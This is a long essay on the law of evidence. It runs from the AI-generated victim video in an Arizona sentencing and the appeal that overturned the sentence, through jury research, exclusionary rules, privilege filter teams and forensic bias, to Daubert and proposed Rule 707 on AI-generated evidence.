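In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, who was unarmed, in a road-rage confrontation at a traffic light in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write a statement for the sentencing in May 2025. She told NPR that she kept hearing in her head what her brother would say (Michigan Public, 2025). She wrote it down, and the family used AI to make a video of him saying it.

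The figure in the video said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. It called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was.

If the prosecutor had offered the video at the trial to prove something about the shooting, the defence would have had several strong objections, the first being that Pelkey never said any of it. But the rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing, where a judge usually decides without a jury. The Arizona Legislature's *13-4426.01. Sentencing; victims' right to be heard* also protects victims and their families, who speak "not as a witness", needn't disclose their statement beforehand, and can't be cross-examined. Both sides must have an opportunity to "explain, support or deny" the statement, but Horcasitas's lawyer didn't object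 to the video.

Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI," and called its forgiveness genuine. He remarked that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence, although the family had asked for it. He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026).

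On appeal, the defence argued that the video had "undue emotional weight" and that Horcasitas had no meaningful chance to rebut it. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family replied that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencings. Prosecutors also argued that Lang hadn't considered the video when he chose the sentence, according to an Associated Press story in The Akron Legal News.

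On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. According to *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026), the court accepted the real footage of Pelkey in the video but found the AI part unreliable because it presented words his sister had imagined as Pelkey's own. The court also held that disclosing the use of AI did not fix this.

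The court admitted that it couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence. Taken literally, the message favoured mercy, yet Lang gave a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted. Perhaps a likeable, forgiving victim made the killing seem worse, or the video may have made no difference to the number of years. The court was willing to act on this uncertainty even though Horcasitas hadn't objected at the time, which normally makes an appeal much harder to win. Horcasitas could also point to Lang's own remarks, whereas jurors in a case like Darden's never announce what moved them. A new sentencing hearing also takes much less work than a new trial.

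Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge. She is prepared to read the same script herself at the new hearing, again before Judge Lang. When she speaks the words herself, they will plainly be a sister's opinion of her brother, and Lang can give them the weight he thinks they deserve.

### Arguments that nobody can check

Courts can be relaxed about arguments when hearers can check them, but hearers often can't. Suppose an argument has fifty steps, one of them is wrong, and a juror has time to check ten. Picking them at random gives her a one-in-five chance of finding the mistake. An advocate who can guess which steps she will check can hide the mistake in one of the others. She accepts the other forty on the advocate's word, as she would accept the testimony of a witness whom nobody had cross-examined.

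A capable opponent can check all fifty steps and show her the bad one. Courts therefore have good reason to rely on the opponent's reply, except when the opponent can't follow the argument either. In 1964 a woman in Los Angeles was robbed, and witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail getting into a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and a moustache. Police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a couple who fitted the description. At their trial, a mathematics instructor explained that the probabilities of independent events can be multiplied. The prosecutor then supplied his own figures, such as one in ten for a yellow car and one in a thousand for an interracial couple in a car, and multiplied them to get one in 12 million.

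The jury convicted Malcolm Collins, and in 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, calling mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society". Nobody had offered evidence for the prosecutor's figures. The traits weren't independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches. Even a correct figure for how rare such couples are wouldn't have been the probability that this couple was innocent. The court doubted that many jurors or defence lawyers could have spotted that last mistake.

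## Are verdicts more accurate when evidence is kept out?

Jeremy Bentham would probably have let the Collins jury hear both the prosecutor's arithmetic and an explanation of what was wrong with it. He attacked the English law of evidence for decades, most fully in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which John Stuart Mill edited into five volumes in 1827. Dufraimont notes that Bentham wanted a "natural" system of procedure with no technical rules.

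### Bentham and the interested witness

English courts in Bentham's day refused to hear whole classes of people. A party to a civil case couldn't testify, and neither could anyone else who stood to gain or lose money from the result. Atheists couldn't testify because they couldn't swear a valid oath. The usual justification was that such people were likely to lie.

Bentham thought courts should hear witnesses who might lie and allow for the risk. Almost every witness has some reason to shade the truth, and the people with the most at stake in a dispute often know the most about it. A court that hears a probable liar can question him and compare his story with the other evidence. Under a fixed ban, criminals also know which witnesses can't testify against them. If atheists can't testify, a burglar can break into a house where only atheists live without fear of the residents' testimony.

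Parliament removed most of these bans during the nineteenth century, and in 1898 it let defendants testify on oath in all criminal cases. Hardly anyone now wants the bans back, although lawyers once defended them as confidently as some now defend the hearsay rule.

Bentham accepted that courts should sometimes refuse relevant evidence because of delay, expense or "vexation", meaning the trouble and distress that giving evidence can cause. If the only person who can confirm the value of some stolen silver lives in Australia, the court should ask whether her evidence is worth the fare and the wait. Bentham would also have excused a Catholic priest from repeating what he had heard in confession. None of these grounds depends on a belief that the fact-finder would misjudge the evidence. Rule 403 covers some of the same grounds, but it also covers unfair prejudice and misleading the jury, which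 Bentham distrusted as reasons for exclusion.

Bentham's argument depends on fact-finders discounting weak evidence by roughly the right amount. A juror who treated a 60 per cent reliable clue as 95 per cent reliable would have judged more accurately if the clue had been excluded, and Bentham had no way of finding out how many real jurors made this kind of mistake.

### What Arizona jurors said in private

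Keeping a topic out of a trial works only if jurors don't raise it themselves while deliberating. To check, researchers have to listen to the deliberations, which they can rarely do. In 1955 a University of Chicago project recorded several federal juries. The outcry led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room, as Devine recounts in *Jury Decision Making*.

Arizona allowed Shari Diamond and her colleagues to film civil juries on the understanding that only researchers would see the tapes, and 95 per cent of jurors agreed to take part, according to the American Bar Foundation (2007). Diamond and Neil Vidmar analysed forty of the deliberations for *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001). Lawyers in American accident cases generally can't tell the jury whether the defendant has liability insurance, in case jurors award more because an insurance company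 will pay. Insurance still came up in about 85 per cent of the deliberations. Jurors often wondered about the plaintiff's insurance too, because they didn't want to award money for medical bills that somebody else had already covered.

Not telling jurors whether a defendant is insured can even make matters worse. Most states require drivers to carry insurance, so many jurors assume that the defendant has it. Diamond and Casper point out in *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (1992) that if he doesn't, jurors may choose a sum they expect an insurance company to pay, and he will have to pay it himself.

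Jurors do try to obey the judge. *Kettleful of Law* (2012), a later study from the same project, counted 78,864 comments in fifty deliberations and found that 17.1 per cent concerned the law the judge had explained. In one deliberation, a juror started to wonder whether a man had been paid for the work hours he missed. A second juror objected that this was speculation, and a third agreed that they couldn't consider it, "even though we would like to". But jurors may still think about a subject after they stop discussing it.

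### Should jurors know what happens to their award?

Diamond and Casper's experiment looked at jurors' discussions and decisions separately. In American price-fixing cases, the jury estimates the damage a company caused, and the judge triples that figure to set what the company must pay. Most courts don't tell the jury about the tripling, because jurors might lower their estimate to avoid giving the plaintiff a windfall.

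In the experiment, 1,022 people called for jury service in Cook County, Illinois, watched a filmed trial about two suppliers of crushed rock who had fixed their prices. A road builder claimed $490,000 in damages, and the suppliers' expert put the loss at $35,000. The versions differed in what the judge told the jury, and everyone wrote down an award before any deliberation. Five of the six versions told jurors to award only what would compensate the road builder:

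| What the judge said would happen to the award | Average award |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $211,960 |
| It will be tripled | $155,281 |
| It will be tripled, but this should not affect your decision | $176,067 |
| It will be tripled to punish and deter price-fixing, so lowering it would defeat the law's purpose | $213,722 |
| The judge will add something if punishment or deterrence requires it | $259,172 |

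Jurors who learned that damages would be tripled wanted to award about a quarter less than jurors who heard nothing about it. Adding an instruction to ignore the tripling made no statistically significant difference to the amounts they favored. But when some of the jurors went on to deliberate, juries given the instruction mentioned the tripling four or five times on average, compared with about twenty times for juries without the instruction.

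Explaining why damages are tripled worked much better, and so did not mentioning the tripling at all. Diamond and Casper had expected jurors who weren't told about it to add money as punishment, but found little sign that they did. Few people have heard of triple damages, so jurors who aren't told about them have no reason to speculate, as they might about car insurance, which almost everyone knows about.

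Jurors who were told only that the judge might add something gave higher awards than jurors who were told nothing or were given a full explanation. Diamond and Casper think that mentioning punishment made the case seem more serious, and that jurors who couldn't tell what the judge would do decided to ensure the punishment themselves.

Diamond and Casper conclude that the correct compensation was between $210,000 and $215,000, because the uninformed jurors and those who heard the explanation both awarded about that much on average. Their conclusion is plausible, but the case was invented, so they had no independent measure of the loss.

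If these results carry over to Cole's trial, excluding the neighbour's report should work better than excluding Cole's record. Jurors are unlikely to imagine on their own that a passer-by identified Cole to a neighbour, but they can easily wonder whether a man accused of a burglary has committed others.

Explanations may not help when a fact changes how jurors remember the rest of the case. In experiments that Casper and others published in 1988 and 1989, people heard a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. Those who knew the search had uncovered evidence of a crime remembered the testimony as more favourable to the officers, and even recalled "facts" that nobody had mentioned. A conscientious juror can't easily correct for this, because she doesn't know her memory has shifted. This is a good reason to keep some facts from jurors. It is also a problem for replacing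 suppression with damages, because the jury in Cole's lawsuit would probably know the police had found the necklace.

### When a better witness is missing

Jurors also notice when somebody who ought to have testified hasn't. For *Omission Suspicion* (2012), Sevier ran six experiments on this. In the main one, 120 mock jurors read about the robbery of a convenience store. A man had phoned the emergency number and named the robber, and police had arrested the suspect a block away with $400 in his pocket. In some versions the caller testified, and participants rated the likelihood of guilt at 5.22 out of 7. In the others, the emergency operator either played a recording of the call or described roughly what the man had said:

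| Why the caller didn't testify | Rating of guilt with the recording | Rating of guilt with the operator's summary |
|---|---|---|
| He had died | 5.00 | 5.39 |
| No reason given | 4.39 | 3.67 |
| The prosecutor wasn't sure he would do well under cross-examination | 3.75 | 2.67 |

The reason for the caller's absence mattered more than the quality of the substitute. In a follow-up study that hinted at the reason instead of stating it, a police officer either mentioned in passing that the caller had died or admitted under questioning that the two had spoken that morning. The average ratings were 4.78 in the first version and 2.33 in the second. Sevier reports similar effects in smaller experiments where criminal defendants and civil plaintiffs relied on hearsay.

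Some of this reasoning is good, since a prosecutor who keeps his own witness away from cross-examination presumably has doubts about him, and jurors should share them. But when the caller had died and so could not be cross-examined, participants rated guilt at 5.19 on average, almost exactly as high as when he testified in person. They penalised the prosecutor for avoiding cross-examination but seem to have given the caller's statement little less weight when cross-examination was impossible. Sevier takes his experiments as evidence that jurors think critically about hearsay, which they do, but this comparison gives defenders of the hearsay rule some support.

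Courts sometimes let a party explain why evidence is missing. In *United States v. Christians* (1999), prosecutors planned to rely on a videotaped confession from a man accused of possessing a gun illegally. He was allowed to watch the tapes unsupervised, and just before the trial the prosecutors found that they were blank. The judge let the prosecutors tell the jury about the blank tapes. An appeals court agreed, because jurors might otherwise have thought the government was hiding something.

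### How suppression can hurt the innocent

When a court suppresses a confession, the prosecutor can't tell the jury why none was presented. Jurors who know that courts suppress confessions may suspect that one was withheld even when none was made. *Do Exclusionary Rules Convict the Innocent?* (McAdams, Dharmapala and Garoupa, 2014) examines how juries respond to the existence of such rules.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and that half of the guilty confess but none of the innocent do. If courts admit every confession, 750 defendants come to trial without one, and 250 of them are guilty. A juror who sees no confession should therefore put the probability of guilt at one third before considering the other evidence.

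Now suppose that courts suppress 40 per cent of confessions and jurors know this. Another 100 guilty defendants appear without a confession, so 350 of the 850 defendants without one are guilty, and the probability of guilt rises to 41 per cent. The absence of a confession now counts for less in favour of the innocent defendants, though they have done nothing differently.

The difference in starting probability can change a verdict. Suppose jurors convict only when guilt is at least 90 per cent probable. If they start from a one-third probability of guilt, the remaining evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least 18 for them to convict. If they start from 41 per cent, a ratio of about 13 is enough. An innocent man who faces misleading evidence with a ratio of 15 would therefore be acquitted in the first case and convicted in the second, even though the jurors reason correctly in both.

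The blog Simple Justice objects that courts suppress evidence far too rarely for jurors to assume that some is missing. If courts suppress only 2 per cent of confessions, the probability of guilt when jurors hear no confession rises only from 33.3 to 33.8 per cent. But jurors' beliefs about suppression affect innocent defendants even when those beliefs are wrong. Jurors who wrongly think that courts suppress half of all confessions will start from 43 per cent. McAdams and colleagues find that the effect on convictions depends on how rational jurors are and on the prosecutor's motives.

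The example also leaves out innocent people who confess. Simple Justice points out that coerced statements and suggestive identifications can mislead a jury, so excluding them may help the innocent directly. It suggests telling jurors that no damning evidence has been hidden from them, though it admits this would occasionally be false. It would be better to tell them truthfully that suppression is rare and explain why they shouldn't guess, because an explanation worked better than a bare instruction in the price-fixing experiment.

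### Courts that hear more

Many courts already work with few accuracy rules. Continental Europe once had strict rules about the weight of evidence. To convict someone of a serious crime, a court typically needed two eyewitnesses or a confession. A court with only one witness therefore had a reason to torture the suspect. Revolutionary France replaced this system with free proof in the 1790s, and other countries followed. French jurors still swear to decide according to their conscience and inner conviction.

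If Cole were on trial in Germany, the neighbour could repeat what the passer-by had told her. The court would also have to look for the passer-by, because German judges must investigate everything that matters to their decision. They can read out a witness's earlier statement instead of questioning him only in certain circumstances. These rules would give Cole some of the protection that the hearsay rule is supposed to provide. Professional judges would deliberate with lay judges and explain the verdict in writing, and a higher court could overturn it if the explanation was poor.

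Commercial arbitrators, private decision-makers whom companies choose to settle their disputes, hear even more evidence. The standard American rules don't require them to follow the law of evidence. A federal court can cancel an award if the arbitrator wrongly refused to hear evidence "pertinent and material to the controversy", so an arbitrator usually takes a bigger risk by excluding evidence than by admitting it. Companies could write the hearsay rule into their contracts if they thought it would produce better decisions, and they seldom do. But they also choose arbitration because it is private and they can pick an expert, so their choice is only weak evidence about accuracy.

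When American judges try cases without a jury, the rules of evidence formally apply, but judges tend to admit doubtful evidence and promise to give it the right weight. In 1981 a federal appeals court said that excluding evidence as unfairly prejudicial in such trials was a "useless procedure."

None of these systems offers a fair test of the American rules. German courts differ from American ones in who investigates, who decides and whether anyone gives reasons for the verdict, and any of these differences could affect how many verdicts are wrong. A country that changes its rules while keeping the same courts should be a better test.

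### England changes its rules

England has done this twice. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 ended the exclusion of hearsay from civil cases and gave judges guidance on weighing it. Suppose the householder sues Cole for the value of the silver. The neighbour may repeat the passer-by's remark, and the judge considers factors such as how soon after the event the passer-by spoke, whether anyone had a motive to misrepresent the facts, and whether the householder could reasonably have called him as a witness. A claimant who didn't bother to look for the passer-by can expect the judge to give the remark less weight, so the Act preserves some of the incentive to find the best evidence.

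Almost all English civil trials have no jury, so the 1995 reform doesn't show how jurors would cope with hearsay. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 does apply to jury trials, but it relaxed the rules less than critics sometimes suggest. It admits the statement of a witness who has died or can't be found, but only if the court knows who the witness was. The remark by Cole's unidentified passer-by wouldn't qualify, although it might be admitted under an older exception for excited statements or if the judge thought justice required it. The judge must also stop the trial if the case depends on hearsay so unconvincing that a conviction would be unsafe.

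The same Act made previous convictions easier to use as evidence. But in *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal said that a single conviction for the same kind of offence will often fail to show a propensity, and that prosecutors must not use a defendant's record to strengthen a weak case. An English court might therefore also exclude Cole's one burglary from four years ago, unless he had used the treacle and brown paper both times.

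Researchers working for the Ministry of Justice published a study of the character provisions in 2009. Such studies can show how often prosecutors use the new powers and what lawyers think of them, but not whether more of the people convicted are guilty. Suppose convictions rose from 60 to 65 in every hundred trials after a reform. The court statistics would be the same whether the five extra people were guilty, in which case the reform prevented five mistakes, or innocent, in which case it caused five.

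### Are the rules there because juries are weak?

Lawyers often say that the rules exist because untrained jurors can't be trusted with difficult evidence. If that were true, judges and juries should often disagree. For their 1966 book *The American Jury*, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 American criminal trials how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of the cases. In 19 per cent the jury was more lenient, and in 3 per cent it convicted a defendant whom the judge would have acquitted. Disagreement was no more common when the evidence was hard to understand, but it was more common when the two sides were evenly matched.

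Later research also counts against the claim that juries are generally incompetent. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* concludes that juries usually use reasonable strategies, though they are occasionally misled. In Diamond and Casper's price-fixing trial, one expert used a statistical model and the other compared the road builder with similar firms. Jurors were neither overly impressed by the statistics nor dismissive of them. They thought the statistician was more expert but less clear, and found the two experts about equally persuasive.

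However, the juries in Kalven and Zeisel's study decided their cases under the exclusionary rules. If the rules work, they may explain why the juries did almost as well as the judges. The judges sometimes knew about convictions or confessions that the jury hadn't heard about, which might explain some of the juries' leniency, but Kalven and Zeisel traced only a small share of disagreements to such facts. More often, the jurors seem to have demanded stronger proof or sympathised with the defendant.

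Agreement can also mean that judges and jurors make the same mistakes. Frederick Schauer argued in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law* (2006) that if people in general give too much weight to a criminal record, judges probably do too, and legal training may not correct this. In his view, even if distrust of juries produced the rules, it doesn't follow that judges sitting alone should relax or abandon them, because judges may need the same protection.

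Dufraimont objects to explaining the exclusionary rules by the weakness of juries, partly because juries are centuries older than the main rules. Some rules make more sense as controls on lawyers, and others may be aimed mainly at lying witnesses. She doesn't think any of these theories explains everything, and she still considers the weakness of juries part of the explanation.

She also asks who jurors are being compared with when they are called incompetent. If the comparison is with judges, the Chicago figures are reassuring. If it is with an ideal reasoner, both judges and jurors will fall short, and the case for excluding an item depends on how people in general handle that kind of evidence. For instance, learning what a search uncovered could lead a judge as well as a juror to misremember testimony. A shared weakness like this makes exclusion easier to justify in principle but harder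 to administer, since somebody has to look at the evidence before keeping it out.

### Verdicts without an answer key

The rate at which judges and juries agree puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. If each case has one correct verdict, then whenever a judge and a jury disagree, one of them is wrong. In a hundred trials with 22 disagreements, the two hundred decisions must include at least 22 mistakes, so judges and juries can't be right more than 89 per cent of the time on average. The average could be much lower. If they were both wrong in ten of the cases where they agreed, there would be 42 mistakes and it would fall to 79 per cent. Bruce Spencer (2007) applied a more elaborate version of this reasoning to a newer set of American trials, and estimated that the juries were right in at most 87 per cent of them.

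None of this shows which verdicts were wrong, or whether the excluded evidence would have corrected them. What counts as a mistake is also unclear. If Cole is guilty but the admissible evidence is weak, an acquittal is factually wrong but legally correct. A study that compares juries with judges doesn't separate these two kinds of accuracy.

Researchers can avoid the problem by using an event whose details they know, as Kovera and colleagues did when they checked witnesses' accounts against a film. The same method could test a rule meant to make verdicts more accurate. Experimenters could stage several thefts, collect the evidence, let half of the mock juries hear what a court would exclude, and count how often each group picked the right person. But volunteers would know that their verdicts couldn't send anyone to prison, and the results would depend heavily on which thefts and suspects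 the experimenters chose.

For *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 people exonerated by DNA tests in the United States. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 76 per cent of them, 21 per cent had faced testimony from informants, and 16 per cent had confessed falsely. Juries heard this evidence because the rules allowed it. These cases can't show that the exclusionary rules are useless, because evidence that a jury never heard can't have led it to convict anyone. But they suggest that the rules let in some of the most dangerous evidence. Judges can also warn jurors about such evidence instead of excluding it. In Canada, according to Dufraimont, they must do so whenever the prosecution relies on an eyewitness identification that the defence says is mistaken.

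## Who examines the evidence in order to exclude it?

Jurors who are warned about an eyewitness still hear the testimony. Keeping evidence from them entirely requires someone else to examine it first, and that person then knows what the rule was supposed to hide. Courts, prosecutors and laboratories handle this problem differently, but most try to ensure that whoever examines the evidence first doesn't also make the final decision.

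### The judge as screener

Suppose the police recorded a defendant confessing, and he says they threatened him. The judge plays the recording and hears from the officers while the jurors are out of the room. If she excludes the confession, the jurors don't learn about it or the dispute over it.

New York judges used to exclude a confession themselves only if it was plainly involuntary. Otherwise jurors heard it, and the judge told them to ignore it if they decided that the police had forced it out of the defendant. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held this procedure unconstitutional. Jurors who are sure that a confession is true will find it hard to care whether it was voluntary, and a guilty verdict doesn't show whether they disregarded the confession.

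A judge who tries a case without a jury has to screen the evidence herself. She plays the recording, rules it inadmissible, and then decides whether Cole is guilty. The Supreme Court noted in *Harris v. Rivera* (1981) that judges in such trials routinely hear inadmissible evidence and that the law presumes they ignore it. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski found in experiments published in 2005 as *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* that judges often failed to ignore it. That failure is the main reason for screening evidence before the decision-maker sees it.

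One solution is for a second judge, if one is available, to rule on the recording. Another is to rule on a description of the evidence. This works well for a gruesome photograph, because the harm comes from seeing it, but not for Cole's burglary conviction, because describing the conviction reveals everything the rule is meant to conceal.

In a civil case, a party that withholds documents as privileged normally lists them by date, author, recipient and general subject, so that the other side can dispute the claim without reading them. If the list doesn't settle the matter, the judge may read the documents privately. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court limited this kind of private review. The government wanted a judge to listen to tapes to find out whether a client had been using lawyers to plan a crime, which would have ended the privilege. The Court held that a judge may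 listen only after the government produces enough other evidence for a reasonable person to think the tapes might show this.

### Filter teams

Police who seize a lawyer's computer or a suspect's phone may collect thousands of privileged messages along with the evidence they want. The prosecutors on the case must not read those messages, and few judges have time to read them all. The Justice Department therefore often sets up a filter team of prosecutors and agents who have no other part in the case.

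The team usually starts by searching the files for the names and addresses of lawyers. Files with no match go to the investigators. Team members read the rest, release what they think is unprotected, and hold back what is privileged. If they aren't sure about a document, they can ask the defence or a judge.

The obvious objection is that the screener works for one of the parties. In 2006 a federal appeals court compared a proposed filter team to a fox guarding a henhouse. It mentioned the case of Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, where a filter team had given investigators recordings of his conversations with lawyers. In 2019 another appeals court objected to a filter team reviewing a Baltimore law firm's emails. Agents had taken tens of thousands of emails, and well under 1 per cent concerned the client under investigation. The court held that judges must decide what is privileged.

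Even an honest team will make mistakes, because it has so much to read. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 seized documents are privileged, and the team classifies 98 per cent of each kind correctly. It will wrongly withhold 980 ordinary documents, which can be released later, and give the investigators 20 privileged ones, which they can't be made to forget once they have read them. A team that worries more about disclosing privileged documents should withhold anything doubtful, but its members are prosecutors, who may worry more about losing evidence.

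Some courts have changed who reviews seized material first. In 2018 a judge appointed a retired judge to review material the FBI had seized from Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer. In 2021 an appeals court approved an arrangement in which the people claiming privilege reviewed the documents before anything went to the investigators. They have a reason to claim too much, but the government can challenge their claims in court. When a filter team reviews the documents instead, investigators can't challenge the withholding of messages they never receive, and a client may never learn that the team let a privileged message through.

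### Telling the examiner things in order

A forensic examiner has to see the evidence, but a laboratory can protect her judgment by controlling what else she knows and when she learns it.

Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron (2006) gave five fingerprint experts a pair of prints and told them it was a notorious mistake, the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings of 2004. In fact each expert received a pair that he or she had declared a match in a real case years earlier. Three of them now said the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stuck to the original answer. Five people is a tiny sample, and few examiners will ever hear anything so suggestive. Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) used a larger group and a more ordinary kind of context. The analysts in a real rape case, who knew that another man had accused the suspect, had concluded that he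 could have contributed to a mixed DNA sample. Seventeen examiners studied the same data without the background. One agreed, four found the data inconclusive, and twelve ruled the suspect out. (Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between laboratories.)

The remedy that Dror and others recommend is called linear sequential unmasking. In Cole's case it would go like this:

1. A case manager reads the police file and gives the analyst only the blood from the window.
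2. The analyst works out the DNA profile, and records which parts of it are clear and which are doubtful.
3. The case manager then gives her Cole's profile, and she compares the two.
4. If the comparison makes her change her mind about the blood, she must leave the first version in the record and explain the change.

She never learns that Cole has a burglary conviction or that he confessed, because neither helps her to read a DNA profile.

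A confession makes it more likely that the blood is Cole's, but hiding it from the analyst prevents double counting, because the jury may hear it as well. The same problem arises with a criminal record that the police have already relied on. Suppose the confession should multiply the odds of guilt by 10, and the blood by another 10, making 100 in all. If the analyst allows for the confession when she interprets a smudged profile, and reports a result worth 100 on its own, jurors who hear both will multiply the odds by 1,000.

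This arrangement depends less on separation than the others. The same analyst eventually sees both profiles, but only after she has committed herself in writing, and Cole's lawyer can read what she wrote.

### Judging the method

American judges are supposed to screen expert testimony by asking how the expert reached the conclusion. Screening it for truth would be hopeless, because most of what an expert tells a jury is beyond the judge's own knowledge.

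The modern test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Many courts had previously asked only whether scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's technique. The Supreme Court held that judges must assess reliability more broadly under Rule 702. They may consider whether anyone has tested the technique, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to testimony from experts who aren't scientists, such as an engineer who examines burst tyres.

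Suppose the burglar left a shoeprint in the flower bed, and an examiner is ready to testify that Cole's boot made it. The judge asks whether examiners have taken tests with known answers, how many they got wrong, and whether this examiner followed the same procedure. She can ask all this without comparing the boot with the print herself. If nobody has tested examiners, years of experience and a confident manner shouldn't be enough for her to admit the testimony.

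As Furman explains, many judges left these questions to the jury, treating the requirements of Rule 702 as matters of weight although the rule makes them conditions of admissibility. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 therefore put the standard of proof into the text. The side offering an expert must now show that it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on enough facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably. If the judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the shoeprint method is reliable, she must exclude the testimony, even if she thinks a reasonable jury could accept it. In May 2026 the advisory committee on the rules of evidence voted unanimously to seek public comment on writing a similar standard into Rule 104, where it would apply to most rulings on admissibility.

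Research suggests that many judges have trouble applying *Daubert*. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. Nearly all supported the judge's role as gatekeeper, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of what makes a theory testable, or of what an error rate is. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) asked Florida judges whether they would admit an expert's study in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read a sound version and others read a version with a basic flaw, such as no control group. The flaws did not reliably affect whether judges would admit the study.

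To justify screening, though, judges only need to be better at it than the jurors they are protecting. In a 2009 experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez, people eligible for jury service noticed when a study had no control group but missed two subtler flaws. This is little evidence that judges are much better. A judge in a real case has some help that the judges in the Florida experiment lacked, including written arguments from both sides and other courts' rulings on the same technique. But earlier rulings can also mislead, since a court that admits shoeprints because other courts always have may be relying on a decision that nobody examined properly.

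### Content, source and method

Screeners can look at three different things, and this affects how much they have to learn:

| What the screener judges | Example from Cole's case | What the screener has to see | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A photograph of the broken window with blood on it | The photograph | Being swayed by it herself |
| Source | Cole's messages to his lawyer | Who wrote to whom | Releasing a message that a friend forwarded |
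| Method | The shoeprint comparison | How the examiner works | Trusting a good method that somebody used badly |

A judge balancing evidence under Rule 403 mostly screens it by content. The judge can consider everything about an item, but is exposed to whatever makes it dangerous. Screening by source takes little effort, and a clerk or a computer can do much of it without reading the evidence, but it is crude. The old English ban on atheist witnesses, for example, excluded honest atheists along with dishonest ones.

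Screening by method falls somewhere between the two. A judge sitting alone could, in principle, rule on the shoeprint examiner's testimony without learning whether the boot matched. In *Daubert* the Court told judges to focus on methods, not conclusions. Four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner*, it conceded that methods and conclusions aren't entirely distinct, because a judge may find too large a gap between the data and the opinion, and she has to look at the opinion to assess that gap.

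### A machine without an expert

Suppose a camera across the street filmed the burglar's face, and a police officer put the picture into a facial recognition program, which matched the face to Cole. If an engineer testifies about the match, Rule 702 applies to the engineer and to the program. If the officer just reports what the screen showed, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies at all, because he offers no expertise and the program isn't a witness. Jeffrey Bellin points out in a forthcoming article that no rule squarely stops an officer even from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

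Proposed Rule 707 was the committee's attempt to close this gap. Its first version required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion coming from a witness. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) dates the Standing Committee's approval of this text for publication to 10 June 2025, and the public could comment from August.

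Nobody had done so by the committee's meeting on 5 November. By its next meeting in May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

Many of the critics thought the rule unnecessary. The Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts were already seeing AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. I find their argument stronger. Judges need the new rule if they aren't already applying Rule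 702 to the officer's testimony, and it would do little harm if they are.

Other critics shared the committee's aim but disliked the draft. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argued that it would encourage the use of unreliable evidence. Setting out how to present a machine's conclusions without an expert could indeed encourage lawyers to do so when they would otherwise have hired one. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A submission in the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to fit models and algorithms, and called for a separate standard for machines. But the same program would then face one test when an engineer vouched for it and another when an officer did.

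The committee's members preferred a longer version. It replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires the side offering the evidence to give the other side fair notice. The side offering the evidence must ordinarily also provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge may accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate.

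The explanatory note to the new draft shows more clearly what a judge would look for. She would consider whether the system's training data represent the people in the case, whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, and whether anyone can reproduce its result. If nobody can explain how the system reached that result, she should usually exclude it, though good validation studies might justify admitting it.

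The note also tells her to check that the tests resembled the case at hand, which matters a great deal for Cole. Suppose the facial recognition program wrongly matches two strangers only once in 100,000 comparisons. If the police already suspected Cole and compared only his face with the burglar's, a false match would be very unlikely. But if they used the same program, with the same error rate, to search a database of a million faces, they should expect about ten false matches, and Cole may be one of them.

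The drafters admit that jurors would have trouble with evidence that passes the test. An expert might persuade the judge before the trial and then not appear in front of the jury, so Cole's lawyer would have nobody to cross-examine. The note suggests the judge could tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Experiments on other instructions suggest this may not achieve much.

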